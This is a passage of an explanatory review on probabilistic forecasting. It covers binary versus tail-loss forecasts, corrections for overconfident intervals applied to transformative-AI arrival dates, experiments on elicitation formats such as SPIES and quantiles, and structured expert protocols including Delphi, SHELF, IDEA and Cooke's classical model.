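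*On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (Taleb and Tetlock, 2013) separates bets with a yes-or-no payoff from exposures whose payoff varies with the size of the event. Most real exposures are of the second kind, which rare extremes and model errors affect most. People who find it too hard to estimate how large an event will be tend to answer the yes-or-no question instead.

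*On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (Taleb, 2019) compares the expected loss from all outcomes above a threshold with a simpler estimate, the threshold multiplied by the chance of exceeding it. For a bell curve and a threshold with a 1% chance of being exceeded, the expected loss is 1.14 times this estimate. For a Pareto tail with index *α*, it is *α*/(*α* − 1) times the estimate, or 11 times when *α* is 1.1. Taleb gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which tried in 2007 to protect itself against a housing "collapse" with positions that gained from a mild fall in prices but lost heavily in a severe one.

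The probability of a large loss can fall while its contribution to expected loss rises, so someone who tracks only the probability may wrongly conclude that the danger has fallen. Taleb shows this by widening a lognormal distribution while keeping its mean fixed. When the log standard deviation rises from 0.70 to 1.71, the chance of a loss above the mean falls from 36% to 20%, but those losses' share of the mean rises from 64% to 80%.

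By 2020 Taleb and Tetlock disagreed about superforecasting. Taleb and colleagues called it a "masquerade" because they thought it used tournaments to judge tails that need the statistics of extremes. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were never meant to do that. Their sponsor, a research agency of the US intelligence community, wanted better answers to questions that would resolve soon, and the question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance. Tetlock and his co-authors conceded that the benefit of their methods probably shrinks towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody knows how quickly.

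They also argued that the two approaches complement each other. A decision-maker has to choose how many false alarms to accept for each real threat caught, and better forecasters can catch as many threats with fewer false alarms. In their illustration, a superforecaster who catches 84% of real threats raises a false alarm in 50% of the harmless cases, compared with 67% for an ordinary forecaster who catches as many. Advocates of precaution need probabilities too, even if they leave them unstated. Without them, they can't dismiss even far-fetched stories of catastrophe, and anyone who tells one can veto genetically modified crops or a particle collider. Tetlock and his co-authors asked what a prudent president would have done in the autumn of 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%.

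Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, denied that the approaches were complementary. They split the expected loss above a threshold *K* into two parts,

*K* × *P*(*K*) + ∫ *P*(*x*) d*x*,

where *P*(*x*) is the chance of a loss above *x* and the integral runs from *K* upwards. For the Pareto example with *K* at 1,000, the first part is 0.5 and the second is 5.0. A good forecast of *P*(*K*) fixes only the first. They added that a small error in a probability can mean an enormous error in the size of loss that goes with it. In the same example, the loss with a 0.05% chance of being exceeded is 1,000, the loss with a 0.005% chance is about 8,100, and the figure grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. They also doubted that refining the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17% would help anyone in practice.

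The expected loss above a threshold is the chance of crossing it multiplied by the average loss once it has been crossed. Taleb's side is right that the chance alone doesn't determine the expected loss, but a forecaster whose probability is ten times too low will get an expected loss ten times too low, even with a perfect understanding of the tail. The president's case involves an error of that size, but the South China Sea case does not. The objection that the probability isn't enough has less force for dates, because arrival within two years is a yes-or-no event. If the benefit of a precaution is known, the probability is enough to decide whether to take it, but it isn't enough if the damage could be of any size.

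Asking several yes-or-no questions about the same loss recovers some of the missing information. In the Pareto example, the chance of a loss above 100 is 0.63% and the chance of one above 1,000 is 0.05%. The ratio between them gives the tail index, but the result is sensitive to small changes in the answers. A forecaster who says 0.03% instead of 0.05% for the higher threshold implies an index of 1.3, which lowers the average loss beyond the threshold from 11 times the threshold to about 4 times.

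### When widening makes a forecast worse

If the forecaster who said 3 to 30 years was already well calibrated, correcting for a 50% hit rate makes arrival within two years look 14 times as likely as it is. The widened 90% interval would contain the truth more than 99.99% of the time. Forecasters who have already allowed for overconfidence are most exposed to this mistake. Toby Ord's 80% interval in *broad timelines*, 3 to 100 years, is already as wide on the log scale as the 80% interval of the table's forecaster would be after correcting for a 60% hit rate. If Ord's interval were also assumed to contain the truth only half the time, the correction would stretch it to between seven months and more than 480 years.

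The right amount of widening also depends on how the forecaster arrived at the number. If Dorst and Mandelkern are right that people give narrow ranges to be informative, widening a range brings it closer to what the forecaster believes. But if the same forecaster also gives a 5% chance that transformative AI will arrive within two years, that figure may need no correction. The psychologist Jon Baron, whose comments appear in Andrew Gelman's *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), expects no mathematical fix to work consistently, though he thinks some psychological methods might help a lot.

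Widening an interval on both sides can also put probability on dates that the evidence excludes. Suppose transformative AI needs data centres that nobody can finish in less than two years. The curve corrected for a 50% hit rate gives 18% to arrival within those two years. Removing that 18% and scaling up the rest moves the median from 9.5 years to 14 and raises the chance of a wait of more than 50 years from 17% to 20%. On the uncorrected curve, the same step moves the median by about six weeks. Two years without an arrival would have the same effect, and the forecaster with the wider curve would then expect a median wait of 12 more years, compared with 9.5 at the start.

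All of these corrections change the forecast's width, meaning how uncertain the forecaster should be. They don't fix an error of location, which is a mistake about where the middle of the distribution lies. Suppose the forecaster is right that the log standard deviation is 0.70, but the median should be 4.7 years instead of 9.5. The right chance of arrival within 2 years is then 11%, and the right chance of a wait beyond 50 years is 0.04%. Widening the forecast to correct for a 50% hit rate raises the forecaster's figures to 18% and 17%. The early tail is then somewhat too large, the late tail is hundreds of times too large, and the median is still twice what it should be.

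A hit rate doesn't show whether the misses came from intervals of the wrong width or from a wrong median. Over many cases like this one, intervals with the right width and the wrong median would contain the truth 74% of the time. Nearly all the misses would be on the early side, so their direction is more informative than the hit rate. In a quiz on unrelated facts, errors in the median fall in both directions and wider intervals cover them reasonably well, but forecasts of transformative AI can all miss on the same side.

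In a 2021 contest run by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, forecasters underestimated progress on two AI benchmarks, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) recounts. Wider intervals would have given more probability to fast progress, but also to slow progress. Since then, Sarma and colleagues report, forecasts of advanced AI have moved earlier and the gap between optimists and pessimists has narrowed. The move to earlier dates is a change in where the forecasts are centred. The smaller gap means that forecasters disagree less, but it doesn't justify a narrower interval for any of them, because they may be converging on the wrong date.

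A correction can also lengthen only one tail. The AI Futures Project publishes its models' output separately from its "all-things-considered" forecasts, which include the forecasters' own adjustments. A forecaster who thinks a model leaves out possible delays can add probability to the late dates only. Widening the curve around its median would also add probability to the earliest dates.

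## Experiments on ways of asking for a distribution

The form of a question affects how wide people make their intervals, so researchers have looked for questions that produce wider intervals and avoid the need to correct them afterwards. According to Haran's doctoral dissertation, *Subjective Probability Interval Estimates*, most attempts either break the estimate into several judgements or don't fix the interval's probability in advance.

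### Spreading probability over bins

In the Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES) method, the forecaster sees the full range of possible values divided into bins and gives each bin a probability, so that the total is 100%. The researcher then computes a 90% interval by starting with the most probable bin, adding neighbouring bins while the total stays within 90%, and including just enough of the next bin to reach 90%.

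Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, compared this method with ordinary questions in three experiments.

| Quantity | Format | Hit rate (90% intended) | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature in Pittsburgh in one month (103 people) | Range | 74% | 24°F |
| | Separate 5% and 95% quantiles | 74% | 33°F |
| | SPIES | 88% | 32°F |
| High temperature in Washington in one month (116 people) | Range | 29% | not given |
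| | SPIES | 74% | 25–45°F, depending on the bins |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected (334 people) | Range | 54% | 18 years |
| | SPIES | 77% | 36 years |

SPIES did better each time but came close to 90% only once. The temperature results are also weaker evidence than they look, because everyone in an experiment was forecasting nearly the same number. The actual highs fell between 67°F and 73°F in Pittsburgh and between 31°F and 40°F in Washington, so unusual weather could have made every format do badly at once. The questions about presidents are a better test because they have 16 different answers.

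SPIES raised the hit rate because its intervals were wider. Their midpoints were not significantly closer to the truth in any of the experiments. If errors follow a bell curve, making the Pittsburgh ranges as wide as the SPIES intervals would by itself raise the hit rate from 74% to 87%, almost exactly the observed increase. Doubling the width of the presidents' intervals should have raised the hit rate from 54% to 86%, more than the 77% that SPIES achieved. The separate quantiles in Pittsburgh had a low hit rate for their average width because a few people gave enormous intervals, which raised the average but added few hits.

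### A SPIES forecast of arrival dates

The invented forecaster whose median for transformative AI is the start of 2037 would fill in eight bins like this.

| Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 28% |
| 2032–2036 | 22% |
| 2037–2041 | 13% |
| 2042–2046 | 9% |
| 2047–2051 | 6% |
| 2052–2056 | 4% |
| 2057–2061 | 3% |
| 2062 or later, or never | 15% |

The most probable bin is 2027–2031. Adding its neighbours one by one brings the total to 85% at the end of 2061. Reaching 90% takes another 5 points, which is a third of the probability in the last, open-ended bin. Haran and colleagues treated open bins as if they were five years wide, like the others. A third of five years is 20 months, so the 90% interval runs from the start of 2027 to September 2063.

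This interval is too short, since the forecaster's distribution doesn't reach 90% until the middle of 2073. It is also lopsided, because the rule collects the most probable bins and all of the excluded 10% lies on the late side. The interval therefore gives no information about very early arrival. Anyone who uses SPIES for AI dates should keep the bin probabilities as well as the interval. Splitting the last bin would show more of the late tail, but it might change the answers.

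### How the bins push the answers

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an even spread over whatever bins they see. Their explanation is that people begin by giving every bin the same probability and then adjust too little. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models an answer as a weighted sum of what the person believes and an equal share for each bin. With *n* bins and a weight of 0.3 on the equal share (a figure chosen for illustration), the stated probability of a bin is

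0.7 × belief + 0.3/*n*.

The invented forecaster believes there is a 28% chance of arrival by the end of 2031 and a 15% chance of no arrival before 2062. Under this formula, the stated probabilities depend on the form.

| Bins on the form | Arrival by the end of 2031 | No arrival before 2062 |
|---|---|---|
| The eight above | 23% | 14% |
| Last bin split into four | 22% | 21% |
| First bin split into single years | 32% | 13% |

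Splitting the late years into more bins makes the late tail 1.5 times as large, and splitting the early years similarly raises the probability of early arrival. A yes-or-no question has two bins, so it pulls small probabilities up towards 50%. If the forecaster just states the probability of arrival by the end of 2031, the formula gives 35%.

The strength of this pull varies. In the Washington experiment, bins 10°F wide led to intervals of about 33°F whether they covered a range of 100°F or 200°F, so people assigned little probability to the ten extra bins of implausible temperatures. Bin width mattered more. Bins of 5°F gave intervals of 25°F and a hit rate of 62%, while bins of 20°F gave intervals of 45°F and a hit rate of 83%. People used more bins when the bins were narrow, but not enough to compensate. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of related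 experiments, also supports the effect but finds that it depends more on context than expected. AI forecasters know much less about the 2080s than Haran's participants knew about winter in Washington, so the bins may influence them more.

### Wider intervals without more doubt

Someone filling in a row of bins may put a few percent in each because the form seems to call for it, so a wider interval doesn't necessarily mean they have become less sure. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, tested this by measuring everyone's confidence in the same way. Participants first made a prediction, such as how many points a football team would score. Some then filled in bins, some gave a 90% interval, and some did neither. Finally, everyone estimated how likely their prediction was to be close to the truth.

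Across ten studies, assigning probabilities to bins usually made people more confident in their predictions. In one football study, participants on average gave their predictions about a 60% chance of coming within five points of the score, but 38% did. Those who filled in bins estimated this chance about 4 percentage points higher than those who didn't. The increase was about 5 percentage points in two basketball studies. Most people had put over half of their probability in the three bins nearest their prediction, and Hu and Simmons think this reassured them that they had been right.

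The intervals derived from the bins were nevertheless wider than directly stated ones in most studies that compared the two. Part of the extra width was probably an artefact, because more than 60% of the basketball participants who first marked the bins they considered possible then gave probability to a bin they had not marked. These participants were online volunteers, not experts, and the rise in confidence shrank over successive predictions. A decision-maker may still prefer the derived interval because it contains the true value more often, but a small probability in an outer bin is weak evidence that the forecaster takes that outcome seriously.

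Complete distributions can also be too narrow. In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2024) asked people about quantities that vary from case to case in ways people know imperfectly. An earlier version of the paper reports that people got the natural variation roughly right but didn't add enough spread for their own ignorance. Suppose a forecaster's model of AI progress gives dates with a standard deviation of 4 years, and the forecaster's uncertainty about where to centre the model has a standard deviation of 6 years. If the two are independent, the forecast should have a standard deviation of √(4² + 6²), or 7.2 years. A forecaster who makes this mistake would report a standard deviation close to 4 years.

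### Judging a range instead of producing one

Anders Winman, Patrik Hansson and Peter Juslin (2004) built a procedure on the finding that people judge intervals better than they produce them. The forecaster sees an interval around their own guess, someone else's guess or a random number, and states the probability that the interval contains the answer. The next interval is wider if that probability is below the target and narrower if it is above. With a target of 90%, a forecaster might give 55% to transformative AI arriving between 2030 and 2045, then 80% to 2028–2060, and stop at 2027–2090 with 90%.

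Haran and colleagues report that the resulting intervals were less overconfident than those people produced directly, but people returned to narrow intervals as soon as they went back to the ordinary question. The procedure seems to reduce overconfidence without teaching people to avoid it, and it gives forecasters no new knowledge of the subject.

Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) devised a simpler version for experts, which some group protocols have since adopted. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then state how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Because they choose their own confidence level, they don't have to imagine what a 90% interval would look like. Haran describes the improvement from this and similar methods as modest and says none of them eliminated overconfidence.

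To compare experts who gave different confidence levels, the organisers must stretch each range to a common confidence level. Suppose an expert says transformative AI will take at least 4 years and at most 20, with a best guess of 9, and is 60% sure of that range. Multiplying the distances from the best guess by 90/60 gives a 90% interval of 1.5 to 25.5 years. Stretching each side on the log scale, as for a lognormal curve, gives 1.8 to 43 years. The choice of method moves the upper limit by more than 17 years, so the expert's four answers don't determine the late tail.

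### Fixed values or fixed probabilities

In SPIES, respondents assign probabilities to fixed values, while in a quantile question they give values for fixed probabilities. Surveys of AI researchers have used both approaches. The choice can change a study's conclusions. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) found that older people were more certain when they gave probabilities, but not when they gave quantiles or intervals.

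The largest comparison is *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, a study by Zhu, Petrov and colleagues connected with the Forecasting Research Institute. They recruited 1,147 people online to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate of the rouble. In one format, participants divided 100% among bins. In the other, they gave the 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles. The same people forecast in both formats over five surveys.

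Quantiles were much better than bins at identifying good forecasters. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first and last surveys was 0.58 for quantiles and 0.26 for bins. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy on the first and last surveys for quantiles, but 17% for bins. Simulations by Zhu and colleagues suggest this is partly because the scores for bin forecasts bunch together when the outcome is unsurprising, and when it is very surprising, the best scores can go to poor forecasters who happened to make an extreme guess.

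Quantiles also confused some people, who gave values that fell as the percentages rose. This can't happen with bins, because any set of probabilities that adds up to 100% is coherent. The study measured how consistently each format ranks forecasters, so it doesn't show which format gives better-calibrated tails.

Ferretti, Guney and colleagues (2016), in *Testing best practices to reduce the overconfidence bias in multi-criteria decision analysis*, also compared fixed values with fixed probabilities and added hypothetical bets. The bets were quite effective at correcting the median, which most of the other methods don't do, but correcting the median doesn't widen the tails.

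### Several point predictions

Eyting and Schmidt (2019), in *Belief Elicitation with Multiple Point Predictions*, asked participants for three predictions of the same quantity under different penalties, rather than for probabilities. If the penalty is *a* per unit of underestimation and *b* per unit of overestimation, the best prediction is the quantile at *a*/(*a* + *b*). Ratios of *a* to *b* of 1:3, 1:1 and 3:1 therefore give the 25% quantile, the median and the 75% quantile.

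In the experiment, 282 students estimated five quantities, including the total of ten dice, the number of dots on a screen and a past temperature in Frankfurt. Half gave point predictions and half gave probabilities for four bins. To detect overconfidence, Eyting and Schmidt calculated how much of each person's probability lay below the true value. This share is spread evenly between 0% and 100% for calibrated forecasts, but clusters near 0% and 100% when forecasts are too narrow. They made 15 comparisons, covering each quantity before and after participants received weak or strong extra information. The bins produced overconfident distributions in eight comparisons and the point predictions in none, even with the most favourable of four fitted curves.

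However, the point predictions were sometimes in the wrong place. People who made them guessed far too few dots, while people who saw bins did not, probably because the bins gave them a clue to the right range. On a score that combines location and width, point predictions did worse than bins for the dots, but about as well or better for the other four quantities. They also took 25% less time in the first round.

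The bins in this experiment gave uninformed students some knowledge, because the organisers knew which values were possible. Nobody knows the right range for the arrival of transformative AI, so bins in a survey about it would pass on the organisers' guess. If that guess were wrong, respondents could make the same error because of it, and their shared error could look like agreement.

### Feedback, practice and reasons for doubt

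The best evidence that training helps is still Alpert and Raiffa's finding that detailed feedback reduces overconfidence. Practice with SPIES might help even without feedback. In the experiment on presidents, ordinary 90% intervals averaged 21 years wide after a round of SPIES and 16 years without one.

Haran studied this effect with strings of 100 numbers that flashed on a screen for two seconds. Participants gave a range meant to hold 90% of the numbers. Their ranges held about 64% before practice with SPIES and 76% to 79% after. In a later experiment, practice helped when the practice numbers were bunched together but not when they were evenly spread. Hu and Simmons then could not reproduce the effect in a cleaner test of whether practice with SPIES widens later intervals. The evidence for feedback is stronger, but AI forecasters can get feedback only on questions that resolve soon.

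Another approach is to make people think about how they could be wrong. In Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), participants chose between two answers and stated lower confidence in their choice if they first considered evidence against it. Weaker prompts have not reliably lowered confidence. When Hu and Simmons asked for a second- and third-best guess, confidence in the best guess tended to rise. Asking people to mark every possible bin lowered confidence slightly in one study and had no clear effect in two others.

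In two exploratory studies, researchers asked people whose confidence had changed after filling in bins to explain why. Many who had become less confident said they had noticed outcomes they hadn't considered, while most who had become more confident said the alternatives looked implausible. A forecaster who expects transformative AI by 2031 may therefore need a credible account of how it could take until 2070, because a bin for the 2070s may only reinforce their sense that such a late date is unlikely.

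### Stretching a first guess

In 2025 the statistician Andrew Gelman proposed a way to get roughly calibrated 50% ranges without correcting for overconfidence twice. The forecaster quickly picks a reasonable range, without aiming for any particular probability, and assumes it has a 33% chance of containing the truth. On a bell curve, a 33% range extends 0.43 standard deviations either side of the centre and a 50% range extends 0.67, so the forecaster makes the range about 1.5 times as wide. Tripling the width of this 50% range gives a 95% range. For positive quantities, the forecaster widens the range on the log scale.

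If a forecaster's quick range for the arrival of transformative AI is 5 to 20 years, the centre on the log scale is 10 years, and each limit is a factor of 2 away from it. Raising that factor to the power 1.5 gives about 2.83, so the 50% range is 3.5 to 28 years. Cubing 2.83 gives about 23, so the 95% range is five months to 226 years.

Gelman tried the method on the quarterback Tom Brady's career passing yardage. His first range was 20,000 to 100,000 yards, which the method stretched to 13,000 to 150,000. The true figure, 89,214, was already inside the first range. One example can't test the method, which relies on the forecaster being about as overconfident as the average person. Mechanical stretching does have some experimental support. *Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision* compares three remedies under fixed values and fixed probabilities, and finds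 that automatically stretching the tails was more effective with fixed values. Like SPIES, stretching widens the range without adding knowledge. It also takes the tails from a curve, so an error in the assumed 33% grows as the range extends outwards.

### Quantiles as extreme as 1%

Most of these experiments tested quantiles much less extreme than 1%. The SPIES experiments used 90% intervals, Zhu and colleagues went only as far as the 5% and 95% quantiles, and the main experiment on point predictions stayed between 25% and 75%. Alpert and Raiffa asked directly for 1% quantiles, and their results remain the clearest evidence of how badly people estimate them and how much feedback helps.

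Eyting and Schmidt came closest with a newer format. In an additional experiment, 89 people forecast the number of heads in 100 coin flips, using either bins or point predictions. The most lopsided penalties were 100 to 1, which makes the best answer a quantile just below 1% or just above 99%. Both groups' distributions were too wide, especially with point predictions, but they were about right when only ten flips remained. Participants knew their answers wouldn't affect their pay, and Eyting and Schmidt assessed whole distributions rather than counting misses at the extreme quantiles. Coin flips also follow a known law, which puts the 1% quantile at 38 heads, but there is no such law for the arrival of transformative AI.

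The people who used bins began by stating a minimum and a maximum. About 80% of them then gave some probability to values outside those limits, usually no more than 10%. A stated minimum is therefore better read as a low quantile of unknown level than as the lowest value the forecaster considers possible.

For very small probabilities, such as that of human extinction, answers can also depend on whether people give percentages or odds of "1 in X". Testing any format at this level takes very many questions. A forecaster whose 1% quantiles miss 3% of the time has about a one-in-five chance of missing at most once in 100 independent questions, and so appearing well calibrated.

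## Structured expert elicitation protocols and their test results

When data can't supply a probability distribution, organisations usually question several experts, and an elicitation protocol is a fixed procedure for doing so. It specifies when the experts see one another's answers and how those answers become a single distribution. *IDEA for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hanea, Burgman and Hemming, 2018) distinguishes between having the experts talk until they agree and having the organisers combine their separate answers by a formula. The choice matters for the tails, because much of a panel's tail probability may come from one or two members who disagree with the rest.

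### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. A facilitator sends every expert the same questionnaire, and the experts answer alone. The facilitator then returns an anonymous summary of the answers, such as the median and the range of the middle half, often with the reasons experts gave. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers settle. In the original form, the experts communicate only through these summaries.

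Anonymity is Delphi's main protection for tail estimates, because an expert who thinks transformative AI could arrive within two years can say so without a senior colleague finding out. The repeated rounds may discourage extreme estimates, since each summary shows outlying experts how far they are from everyone else. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, a study of surgery for childbirth injuries, criticises Delphi for removing uncertainty by forcing agreement. This is too harsh on versions that can stop without a consensus, but the risk is real. If the experts' median dates range from 2029 to 2060 in the first round and from 2034 to 2042 in the third, readers can't tell from the final numbers whether the experts learned from one another or moved closer for comfort.

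### SHELF

SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, is a workshop procedure by the statisticians Anthony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. In a common version, each expert privately writes down the limits of the plausible range, then a median, then the 25% and 75% quantiles. The facilitator fits a curve to each expert's numbers and shows the group all the curves. After discussing their differences, the experts agree on one distribution to represent what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them, though their own beliefs may still differ.

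Two steps are meant to protect the tails. First, the experts consider the limits before a central figure can anchor them. Selvidge's experiment gives some reason to doubt this order, because intervals missed the true value more often when the extremes were assessed first. Second, the facilitator reads out what the fitted curve implies, such as its 5% and 95% quantiles, and the group can object. Falconer, Frank and colleagues (2022) note in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* that earlier work found immediate visual feedback of this kind helpful.

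The feedback is needed because the middle quantiles barely constrain the tails. The invented forecaster whose median for transformative AI is the start of 2037 has 25% and 75% quantiles of 4.5 and 22.5 years. A lognormal curve through these three points puts the 95% quantile at 72 years. A log-Student curve with three degrees of freedom fits the same points but has fatter tails, and puts it at 121 years. If a group checks only the middle of the curve, the analyst's choice between these two curves changes the 95% quantile by 49 years.

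### IDEA

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate. Experts research the question on their own and answer it in Speirs-Bridge and colleagues' four-step format, in which they choose their own confidence level. The facilitator converts every range to a common confidence level and shows the group all the answers without names. The experts discuss the differences, then each privately gives a second estimate, and the organisers average these second estimates.

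The private second estimate is the main protection for honest tail estimates, because experts don't have to agree with the group or defend their final numbers in front of it. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues, cites peer pressure as the reason for keeping both rounds anonymous and not seeking consensus.

*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested IDEA on 14 future quantities at the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish on one reef. Seventy-six people in eight groups answered the first round by email. Fifty-eight stayed for the second round, and 45 of them changed at least one answer. Group averages almost always beat individual answers, and discussion improved both. Professional background did not clearly predict who would do well.

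Discussion helped partly by exposing mistakes. One participant had estimated the starfish density at 60 per survey tow and corrected it to 0.6, when the true figure was 0.14. In a group of ten, the original answer alone would have raised the average best guess to at least 6. A panel on AI could use the same step to find out what each member means by "transformative", though a facilitator may not always be able to tell a misreading from a minority view.

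The protocol has two weaknesses in the tails. Hemming and colleagues averaged the experts' lower and upper limits separately, a form of quantile averaging that can hide disagreement. They also point out that the four-step question does not elicit how the remaining probability is split outside the range. If a panel's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 2029 to 2060, the chance of arrival before 2029 could be anywhere between 0% and 20%.

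Other evidence on IDEA is encouraging but thin. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, it did well against prediction markets in early studies. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by a team that helped develop the protocol, cites accurate predictions of which research findings would replicate. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts*, a New Zealand study of risks to coastal bays, found that experts agreed more after working in groups but were also less certain. However, *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* found little empirical evidence for the usual recommendations on most elicitation design choices.

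### Cooke's classical model

In Roger Cooke's classical model, each expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the target questions and for a set of seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. The experts may discuss the questions beforehand, but they answer individually and don't need to see one another's numbers. The analyst scores each expert on the seed questions, then averages the experts' distributions, weighted by these scores. This scoring protects the tails because experts whose intervals miss the true answer too often lose influence.

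Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the mathematics. The three quantiles divide the possible values into four bins, which should contain the true values with probabilities

*p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

If *s*₁ to *s*₄ are the shares of the *N* true values that actually fall in each bin, the relative entropy

*I*(*s*, *p*) = Σ *sₖ* ln(*sₖ*/*pₖ*)

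measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones. For an expert whose probabilities are right, and for independent questions, 2*N* × *I*(*s*, *p*) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the p-value, the chance that such an expert would get a statistic at least as large as the one observed.

Suppose an expert answers 20 seed questions, and the four bins contain 6, 4, 4 and 6 of the true values. The relative entropy is 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.05) + 2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.45), or 0.75. The test statistic is 2 × 20 × 0.75, or about 30, and the calibration score is about one in a million.

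| True values in the four bins | Hit rate of 90% intervals | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 9, 9, 1 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 2, 8, 8, 2 | 80% | 0.62 |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 70% | 0.10 |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 | 60% | 0.006 |
| 6, 4, 4, 6 | 40% | 0.000001 |
| 4, 12, 4, 0 | 80% | 0.009 |

With 20 questions, the calibration score penalizes moderate overconfidence only slightly. In the second row, twice as many true values fall in the tails as should, and the expert still scores 0.62. The last row has the same hit rate, but most of the true values are below the expert's medians, which lowers the calibration score. If the quantities were dates, this expert would usually expect events too late.

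An expert could get a good calibration score with very wide intervals, so Cooke also scores information. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, if known, and extends it at both ends, usually by 10% of its width. The analyst then spreads the probability of each bin evenly over the part of the range that the bin covers. If *rₖ* is bin *k*'s share of the range, the information score is

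Σ *pₖ* ln(*pₖ*/*rₖ*),

averaged over the questions. Narrower intervals score higher.

An expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that maximizes the product of the combined distribution's two scores on the seed questions. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does, because it can vary by several orders of magnitude. If one expert scores 0.62 on calibration and 1 on information, and another scores 0.10 and 2, the first gets about three-quarters of the weight despite being half as informative.

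### The finite range

The range used for the information score also sets where each expert's distribution ends. Suppose the invented forecaster, whose 5% and 95% quantiles are May 2028 and the end of 2098, gives the widest answers on a panel. With a log scale and a 10% extension, the range stops in 2133. The forecaster gives a 2.4% chance to later dates, which the model moves to earlier ones. An ordinary scale is worse, because the range then stops in 2106 and starts more than five years before today, which puts four-fifths of the probability meant for dates before May 2028 in the past.

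This truncation leaves each expert's 5% and 95% quantiles unchanged, so it matters little to a user who needs nothing more extreme. It matters more for estimates of damage, because losses beyond the 95% quantile can make up most of the average loss. The analyst could extend the range further, but Cooke warns that a large extension makes all experts look informative and shrinks the differences between them.

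### How experts and combinations have scored

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) collects 49 studies carried out since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions on subjects such as ice sheets, volcanoes and food-borne disease. About three-quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 0.05, which a well-calibrated expert should get only about one time in twenty. These specialists were answering questions from their own fields, so the result extends the laboratory findings to working experts.

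Combining experts' distributions helps a great deal, even when every expert gets the same weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) lists the scores for 33 of these studies, and the equal-weight average scored below 0.05 in only one. Experts miss in different directions, and averaging their distributions produces a wider one that reflects some of that disagreement.

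Colson and Cooke tested whether performance weights do better still. They calculated the weights from 80% of a study's seed questions, tested them on the rest, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, judged by the product of calibration and information. If the methods were equally good, a result at least that strong would have a probability of 0.001. In the larger collection, Cooke and colleagues found that performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of 49 studies.

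The advantage of performance weights came from narrower distributions. On the held-out questions in the 49 studies, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, and a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. The performance-weighted distributions were about twice as informative, which Cooke and colleagues equate to halving the length of the 90% interval. Narrower distributions are valuable to an engineer who needs a usable range, but less so to someone mainly worried about missing probability in the tails, because equal weights were at least as well calibrated.

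Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts' scores differ only by luck. For each study, they created 1,000 panels of imaginary experts by shuffling the panel members' answers to each question. If luck explained the differences, the real panel's average calibration score would beat 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. This suggests that some experts are better at judging their own uncertainty, at least across questions on one subject in one session.

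### The critics and the replies

Robert Clemen was the first to ask whether performance weights work on questions not used to set them. As Colson and Cooke recount, Clemen left out one seed question at a time, predicted it with weights based on the others and found performance weights ahead in 9 of 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40.

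Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads, another gives it 20%, and half the tosses come out heads. If the experts are weighted by how well they predicted the tosses, they get equal weight, and their combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one tail to test the forecast on, the first expert gets four times the second's weight, and the combined chance of tails drops to 32%. Leaving out one head lowers the combined chance of heads by the same amount. The bias is real, but it is about as large as it can be when the experts tie exactly, so the example doesn't show how much it affected Clemen's result.

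Testing on 20% of the seed questions also has a weakness, because a study with ten seed questions has only two for each test. The chance that both true values fall inside an expert's 90% intervals is 81% if the expert is calibrated, and still 49% if those intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time. A single split therefore provides almost no evidence about the tails, and the evidence comes from pooling many splits and studies.

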